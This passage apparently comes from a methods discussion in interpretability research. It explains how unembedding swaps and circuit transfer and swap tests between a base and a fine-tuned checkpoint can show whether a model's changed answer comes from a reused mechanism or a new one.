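If the change is in the read-out, swapping the two models' unembedding matrices should swap their answers. The earlier model's final vector would give "No" with the new matrix, and the fine-tuned model's final vector would give "Yes" with the old one. If the swap reverses only a third of the answers, the read-out accounts for about a third of the change, and the rest happened earlier in the network.

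We would have evidence for a change of use if each circuit worked in the other checkpoint to within the noise, and the swaps moved the answers in both directions much more than the controls did. The earlier checkpoint should also carry out the same steps on some other text, such as the neutral question about spiders. Low overlap between the circuits wouldn't count against this reading if they passed the transfer and swap tests.

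Failed transfers and swaps don't by themselves show that the mechanism has changed, because fine-tuning may have kept the same steps but encoded their results in a format that the earlier checkpoint's layers can't use. Researchers also need direct evidence that the steps are different. Suppose that replacing the information about what a spider is has no effect on the fine-tuned model's "No", while replacing the activations at "right?" turns it into "Yes". The model would then seem to be reacting to the form of the message. If the earlier checkpoint shows no such reaction on any of the held-out texts, the step is probably new. This conclusion is always less secure than a finding of reuse, because one text is enough to show that the earlier checkpoint already had the step, while ruling that out would require testing every possible text.

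Several results would not settle whether the mechanism changed. The circuits might transfer in only one direction, as can happen when one is larger than the other. Random components might affect the answers as much as the chosen ones, or the chosen ones might account for only a small part of the change. The conclusion might also depend on where the researchers set the pass mark, or on whether they replace missing signals with averages or with signals from another text. And if neither circuit reproduces its own model's behaviour well, comparing the two can't answer the question.
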